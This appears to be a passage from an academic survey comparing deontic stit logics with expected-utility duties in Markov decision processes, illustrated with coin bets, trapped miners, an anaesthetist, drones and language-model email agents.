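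The circularity doesn't harm the logic, because the truth condition for ⊗ works with any values, wherever they come from. One could also treat the values as mere notation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) takes two utility functions to mean the same thing when they refer to the same preference ordering. On that view, writing a duty as a value is only a translation, and a translation can't justify the duty. If a designer constructs the values so that *b* and *c* come out best, checking whether the agent has the duty is pointless, because the answer has to be yes.

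Giving the values an independent source can avoid the circle. Suppose that success is worth 10, and that the fuel used by *a*, *b* and *c* subtracts 0, 1 and 3. Their expected values are then 6, 7 and 6, so the agent ought to take *b* and reach the goal with probability at least 0.8. Nobody set this threshold by hand. But it comes from weighing success against fuel, and a separate duty was meant to keep that sort of trade-off out of the mission reward.

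EAU therefore seems most useful for auditing an existing reward, where its duties are informative on the descriptive reading. When a designer imposes a duty from outside, the PCTL formula determines the duty and R_d adds nothing to the account.

### Starting from the duties

Another option, used by Van Berkel and Lyon in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), is to drop the values and have the model specify which histories are acceptable for each agent at each moment. An agent's obligations are whatever is true on all of that agent's acceptable histories. The model must give every agent at least one action whose histories are all acceptable. In the three-action example, the designer marks the histories of *b* and *c* as acceptable and needs no numbers.

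When van Berkel and Lyon later compared ten readings of "ought implies can", they again left out utilities, because anyone who uses the utilitarian models must accept one particular reading. The 2019 paper also shows how to recover a ranking of choices from the acceptable histories. Any choice that does not guarantee what is obligatory ranks strictly below one that consists only of acceptable histories. The values are then derived explicitly from the duties, so the account is not circular.

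This approach leaves more work to the designer. A value function, once written, determines the best actions at every moment, including moments after a breach. Without one, the designer must specify the acceptable histories separately at each moment, perhaps with a rule such as "those on which the agent meets the bound". That rule gives no guidance when no action meets the bound, and the agent has no reward to learn from. The logic also does not explain why some histories are acceptable, although that may be a question for ethics or law.

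### Several moral theories in one model

A designer may also doubt that any single moral theory is the right one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) defines a *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process*, which replaces the reward with a set of moral theories and a ranking of them that allows ties. Each theory has its own way of evaluating outcomes, such as by utilities or broken duties. The people with a stake in the system choose the theories.

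In the paper's example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With a utility of -10 for each death, waiting has an expected utility of -8.4 and stealing has one of -5. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while a duty not to steal favours waiting.

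A single reward could include a penalty for theft, but any penalty fixes how many thefts are as bad as one death. Here Hal ought to steal if the penalty is below 3.4 and wait if it is above, as though a theft could be about a third as bad as a death. Kolker and colleagues object to such equivalences because, if an injury counts as -10 and a death as -100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they think does not match intuition.

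Their method instead evaluates the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a theory, another choice could have avoided the violation, and the chosen action made the violation more likely. The method selects the policy with the lowest probability of regret. If Hal steals, he breaks the duty in every outcome, so the probability is 1. If he waits, he has grounds for regret only if he dies, so the probability is 0.84. Hal should therefore wait if the two theories are ranked equally.

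That verdict is hard to accept, and it exposes a weakness in the method. Breaking a rule with certainty scores 1, however minor the rule, and so counts for more than an 84% chance of death. Ranking utility above the duty reverses the verdict, because stealing then gives no ground for regret. The method avoids an exchange rate between theft and death, but somebody still has to choose the ranking, and the answer depends on that choice.

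## Knowledge, belief and other agents

EAU defines "ought" without reference to what an agent knows. An agent's duties at a moment depend on the values of the histories and the probabilities in the model, so it can have duties it could never work out. It can act on its duties reliably only if it knows which state it is in, how likely each outcome is, and what each outcome is worth. Makarova and Abbas note that a learning agent usually discovers the rewards while trying to maximise them. But its policy π(s) takes the state as input, so the agent must always be able to tell which state it is in.

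### A bet on a hidden coin

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, present three versions of a bet that Horty devised to test how ignorance affects duties. Agent β puts a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and covers it. Agent α can then bet heads, bet tails or refrain. The value r of refraining is 5 in one version, 10 in another and 0 in the third.

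| | Coin is heads up | Coin is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrain | r | r |

The coin is already on the table when α chooses, so there are two possible moments of choice, and at each one every action has one certain outcome. EAU and DAU therefore give the same duties. With r = 5, α ought to gamble either way, betting heads if the coin is heads up and tails if it is tails up.

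In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, K_α A ("α knows that A") is true at an index if A is true at every index that α cannot distinguish from it. Since α ought to gamble at both moments, α knows that it ought to gamble. Yet it does not know which bet would win, and it could keep 5 for certain.

With r = 10, refraining ties with the winning bet, so α has no duty to refrain, even though only refraining is sure to bring 10. With r = 0, α knows that it ought to win, but this doesn't help it choose a bet. It is able to win in the sense of ◇[α cstit: win], because one of its actions guarantees winning, but it is not able to win knowingly, which would require ◇K_α[α cstit: win].

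Ramírez Abarca (2023) points out in *Logics of Responsibility* that a well-known case about trapped miners has the same structure as the version with r = 5. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and water is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. On this analysis, the rescuer, who doesn't know where the miners are, ought to block a shaft.

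A modeller can avoid these verdicts by merging the two moments into one and treating the position of the coin, or of the miners, as chance. If both positions are equally likely, each bet is worth 5. Then α has no duty when r is 5, ought to refrain when r is 10, and ought to gamble when r is 0. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, so the rescuer ought to block neither. All four answers are sensible, but the merged model describes what the agent can see rather than the situation it is in. Somebody also has to supply the probability, and if β always puts the coin heads up and the designer knows this but α doesn't, it is unclear whether the probability of heads should be 1 or 0.5.

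### Choosing a type of action

An agent α that cannot see the coin can still bet heads. Horty and Pacuit model this with action types: betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up are two action tokens of one type. The agent chooses the type, and the situation determines which token results. So α can knowingly bet heads, but it cannot knowingly bet correctly, because the correct type of bet differs between the two moments and α cannot tell them apart. In general, an agent sees to it that A in the epistemic sense if the type of action it takes guarantees A at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one.

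Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) bases duties on these types. As Ramírez Abarca's thesis presents the definition, one type is at least as good as another if, at every moment the agent might be at, every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second. An agent has an epistemic duty to see to A if every optimal type guarantees A at all those moments.

With r = 5, betting heads is better than refraining at one moment and worse at the other. The same goes for betting tails, so all three types are optimal and α has no duty to gamble. With r = 10, refraining dominates both bets, and α ought to refrain. With r = 0, each bet dominates refraining, so α ought to gamble, but it has no duty to win because neither bet guarantees a win. (The thesis lists refraining as optimal here too, which doesn't fit its own definition, but this does not affect the conclusion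 about winning.)

The miners example shows the limits of this approach. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners in both cases, while blocking either shaft saves ten in one case and none in the other. Dominance again ignores the sizes of the gains and losses, so all three types are optimal. The rescuer no longer has a duty to gamble with ten lives, but has no duty to avoid the gamble either.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, obtain such duties differently. In Horty's models, an agent's ignorance is about which *moment* it is at, so K_α A can be true only if A is settled. Even while α is betting heads, the formula "α knows that it is betting heads" is therefore false. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca instead define ignorance between *indices*. α cannot distinguish an index at which it bets heads on a heads-up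 coin from one at which it bets heads on a tails-up coin, but it can distinguish both from any index at which it bets tails.

The version without action types relies on two conditions. The *own action condition* says that an agent cannot distinguish between the histories in its own action, so it never knows more about the outcome than its action guarantees, and never knows what others are choosing at the same time. *Uniformity* says that an agent has matching choices at moments it cannot tell apart. These matching choices replace types. Ramírez Abarca proves that each of Horty's models with types has a counterpart without them, in which the corresponding duties are the same. The version without types also has a complete set of axioms, while in 2023 it was still unknown whether Horty's logic had one. The choice between the two versions matters less for an MDP, because its actions already have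 names.

### An anaesthetist with the wrong chart

The most important contrast with EAU comes from adding beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, borrow a case from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly otherwise. The patient has just eaten, but the anaesthetist thinks it 90% likely that the patient has fasted because of a mistake in the chart.

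| | Patient has fasted | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The paper distinguishes three oughts:

- The *objective* ought is Horty's dominance ought at the actual moment. The patient has eaten, so the anaesthetist ought to refuse.
- The *subjective* ought compares actions across all the moments she might be at. Giving the anaesthetic is better at one moment and worse at the other, so she has no duty either way.
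- The *belief-based* (or doxastic) ought ranks actions by expected value according to her beliefs. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and refusing is worth 0, so she ought to give it.

EAU also maximises expected value, but with the model's probabilities. At the actual moment the anaesthetic kills the patient with probability 1, so Q(give) = −1, Q(refuse) = 0, and the anaesthetist ought to refuse. The two theories use the same values and the same rule but give her opposite duties. Makarova and Abbas regard the 2021 logic as the closest in the stit literature to their own use of expected utility. They mention its treatment of conditional probability and its focus on belief revision as differences, but the anaesthetist's duties differ because the two theories take their probabilities from different sources.

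A hospital that wants to prevent another death needs to know that refusing was the right action, while a tribunal deciding whether to blame the anaesthetist needs to know what made sense given her beliefs. The belief-based duty also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, and −1 is very mild for a death. At −10, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 by her own beliefs, so she ought to refuse.

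Belief-based duties are good guides to action because an agent that has such a duty knows that it does and can knowingly fulfil it. But they are too forgiving, because the definition accepts whatever probabilities the agent has. An anaesthetist who was 90% confident because she never opened the chart would have the same duty. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, cites a stricter standard in Article 20, under which providers must act at once if they "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules. The words "have reason to consider" cover a provider who ignored the evidence. Expressing such a duty would require a second set of probabilities, based on the available evidence.

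The logic can express conditional beliefs, for example, that if the anaesthetist had learnt that the patient had eaten, she would have been certain that the anaesthetic would kill. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen leave duties that depend on such learning to future work.

In practice, EAU's probabilities are someone's beliefs too. A model checker's report on the drone's duties relies on the designer's estimate that a move succeeds 70% of the time. If strong wind lowers the true figure to 40%, the report still describes what the drone ought to do given the designer's belief that it is 70%.

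### Two corners that look alike

In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent does not see the state, but receives an observation whose probability depends on it. The agent can use its past observations and actions to calculate a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in.

Suppose the drone's satellite navigation fails and it is at one of two corners that look the same to its camera. At one, the playground is straight ahead, and at the other it is to the side, where *around* leads. The drone assigns each corner a probability of 0.5. Whichever move it chooses, its chance of entering the playground is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

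Suppose the drone has a duty to stay out of the playground at the next step with probability at least 0.75. At each corner, one of the two moves would keep it out with probability 0.9, so it can fulfil the duty and keep flying. But it can't do so knowingly, and the only safe choice it can identify is to land.

The drone's guarantee depends on where the knowledge operator is placed. If the drone flies ahead, it *knows* only that P≥0.3(X ¬playground), because 0.3 is the probability at the worse corner. By its own beliefs, the probability of staying out of the playground is 0.6. An extension of EAU would have to decide which of these numbers a duty refers to. If it uses the known bound, a very unlikely state can determine whether the duty is met, but if it uses the believed probability, an overconfident drone can satisfy a bound that it ought to fail.

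The drone can also hover and take a second picture, which identifies the corner correctly 90% of the time. If the picture shows the playground ahead, the drone's belief that the playground is ahead rises to 0.9. Going around then keeps the drone out of the playground with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, which meets the bound. A drone in an ordinary MDP would have no reason to take the second picture, because its policy already receives the state.

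EAU would also have to restrict strategies so that the agent takes the same type of action at any two moments with the same record of signals and actions. Checking duties would become much harder. Even a few states allow infinitely many belief states, so value iteration could no longer use a finite table. Whether any policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability is undecidable in general. A practical tool would have to limit the agent's memory or the length of its runs.

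### Other agents as chance

Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that they have "lumped" all other agents into the model's non-determinism and chance. As a result, the model no longer guarantees independence, the constraint that agents who choose at the same time cannot restrict each other's choices.

An example from Ramírez Abarca's thesis illustrates this. Two gamblers, Nikolai and Dolokhov, each place a coin on a table at the same time, and a casino pays them according to the result:

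| | Dolokhov plays heads | Dolokhov plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Nikolai plays heads** | 10 | 5 |
| **Nikolai plays tails** | 9 | 4 |

Heads is better than tails for Nikolai by 1 whatever Dolokhov does, so under DAU he ought to play heads. To turn this game into an MDP, a designer estimates Dolokhov's behaviour from past games. Suppose Dolokhov played heads in 10% of the past games when Nikolai played heads, and in 90% when Nikolai played tails. Then heads has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and tails has one of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so under EAU Nikolai ought to play tails.

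Switching to tails is good advice if Dolokhov peeks at Nikolai's coin before choosing, but bad advice if the pattern arose because a third person was tipping both of them off, since the switch would then have no effect on Dolokhov. The thesis distinguishes probabilistic independence from causal independence, and Horty's theory relies on causal independence. A table of transition probabilities records only how often events happened together, so it does not show which kind of dependence produced the pattern.

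Group duties disappear as well. Horty extends his theory to groups by ranking their joint actions, according to *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*. As a group, Bentzen's two friends ought to see to it that both go into town, because that outcome is worth 3, while both staying at home is worth 2 and only one going is worth 1. Neither friend has this duty individually under DAU, so a group can have a duty that its members lack, even when the group can fulfil it only if each member does a particular thing.

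EAU can make the friends' position worse. If each models the other as going with probability 0.2, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and that of staying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Each friend therefore ought to stay at home, but if both do, the pair fails in its duty to go. A single-agent MDP cannot represent this failure. The operator of a fleet can treat all its drones as one agent, but ten drones with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, and the model then does not specify what any single drone ought to do.

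Blame also depends on what an agent knows. Ramírez Abarca, following Broersen, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it also does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it also intends the outcome. The anaesthetist is causally but not informationally responsible for the death, because she didn't know that the patient had eaten.

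A model can assign responsibility only to the agents it contains. The published model of the case has only the patient and the anaesthetist, so it cannot assign blame to the nurses who drew up the chart. An MDP of the anaesthetist's decision would have just one agent, and the nurses' mistake would be a chance event with a small probability. This may be good enough for planning another operation, but an inquiry into what happened needs a model that includes the nurses as agents.

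### Intention and guilty minds

McNamara observes that Horty's models don't represent intentions, and EAU inherits this gap. Suppose one drone crosses the playground because that is the shortest route, and another because somebody rewarded it for leaking over children. On the same map, both take the same actions and guarantee the same outcomes, so no cstit formula distinguishes them.

The drones' rewards do differ, so the designer can tell them apart by moving the playground in the model. Only the second drone's optimal policy will follow it. This test can substitute for intention when the reward is known, although it equates what an agent intends with what its policy is optimal for.

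Criminal law often requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, and distinguishes several grades of it. In *Deontic epistemic stit logic distinguishing modes of mens rea* (2011), Broersen matches such grades with violations of different obligations. A duty not to cause a death forbids [α cstit: death], while a duty not to cause one knowingly forbids only K_α[α cstit: death]. The anaesthetist causes a death without knowing it, and so breaks only the first duty.

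Recklessness lies between the two, and probability bounds seem well suited to defining it, but the definition would have to use the agent's beliefs. The formula K_α[α cstit: P≥0.1(F death)], "α knowingly creates at least a 10% risk of death", is false of the anaesthetist. The 10% risk exists only in her beliefs, and for all she knows the patient has fasted and the anaesthetic carries no risk.

### Duties on interpreted systems

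Rong and Ding's 2025 temporal deontic stit logic keeps several agents but drops values and probabilities. Its models are *interpreted systems*, in which each history is a sequence of numbered stages. Duties come from what the model marks as allowed, much as in van Berkel and Lyon's logic, but here the model marks each agent's actions at each stage.

Rong and Ding's logic is more flexible about time than EAU. Somebody who borrows money without a fixed repayment date has to pay interest every year *until* they repay the principal. The logic can express this by placing a duty inside an "until" formula. EAU's grammar allows "until" inside a duty but not the reverse, so it can express what the borrower owes this year but not that the duty persists.

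Rong and Ding include an operator for what all the agents jointly see to, but they assign duties only to individuals. They note that an ought without an agent could require coordination, such as playing a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by deviating alone. They leave out this kind of ought because they think the law should not need it, but the two friends and the drone fleet do need something like it.

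Interpreted systems come from research on what the parts of a distributed computer system know, so they would be a natural place to add knowledge to a logic of duty, although Rong and Ding do not do so. They prove that their logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid, but this does not yet provide a usable tool. Lawniczak encoded an earlier temporal deontic stit logic in the proof assistant Isabelle and could prove most of its axioms automatically, but the model finder found no model, probably because that logic has only infinite ones. EAU's algorithms solve an easier problem because they check a formula in one finite MDP that the designer supplies.

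### Language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, such as one that answers a company's email, somebody first has to construct that MDP. The actions are the easiest part to define, because the program around the language model already logs steps such as running a command, sending a message or asking the user. The transition probabilities have to be estimated from trial runs. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 runs, so an MDP with 1,000 states and ten actions in each would need nearly four million. Rare harms require more runs per action, because showing that a risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without an accident.

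Rewards are harder to determine. The scores that a developer used in training apply to training tasks, not to the states of a company's mailbox. An analyst could try to infer a reward from the agent's behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal. If the analyst chooses a reward because it makes the observed behaviour optimal, then under that reward the agent has never broken a duty. It seems better for the operator to write down what the outcomes are worth to the business and the people affected. The resulting duties reflect what the operator wants from the agent, and an analyst can check the logs to see whether the agent complies.

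Teams of agents raise the problem of independence again. Suppose two copies of a model each have a 50% chance of editing the same file. If they choose independently, both edit it in 25% of cases. If they receive the same prompt and the same random seed, they always make the same choice, so both edit it in 50% of cases. Someone who had only each copy's own probability and assumed independence would underestimate the number of conflicts by half in the second case.

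The method is already practical for a single narrow decision. Suppose an assistant has written an email that contains a client's private data, and it can either send the email or first ask the user to confirm the address. Sending it to the right person is worth 10, sending it to a stranger is worth −200, and asking first is worth 8. If the address is wrong with probability e, the expected value of sending is 10(1 − e) − 200e = 10 − 210e, so the assistant ought to send without asking only if e is below about 0.0095.

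The assistant might put the chance of a mistake at 0.5% when asked, even though 3% of similar addresses in the logs were wrong. If that answer reflects its beliefs, sending is worth 8.95 and the assistant has a belief-based duty to send. If the formal model uses the logged frequency instead, sending is worth 3.7, and under EAU the assistant ought to ask. The operator has good reason to use the logged frequency, because a language model's stated confidence is just more text it produces and may not match the real risk or whatever drives the agent's choices.
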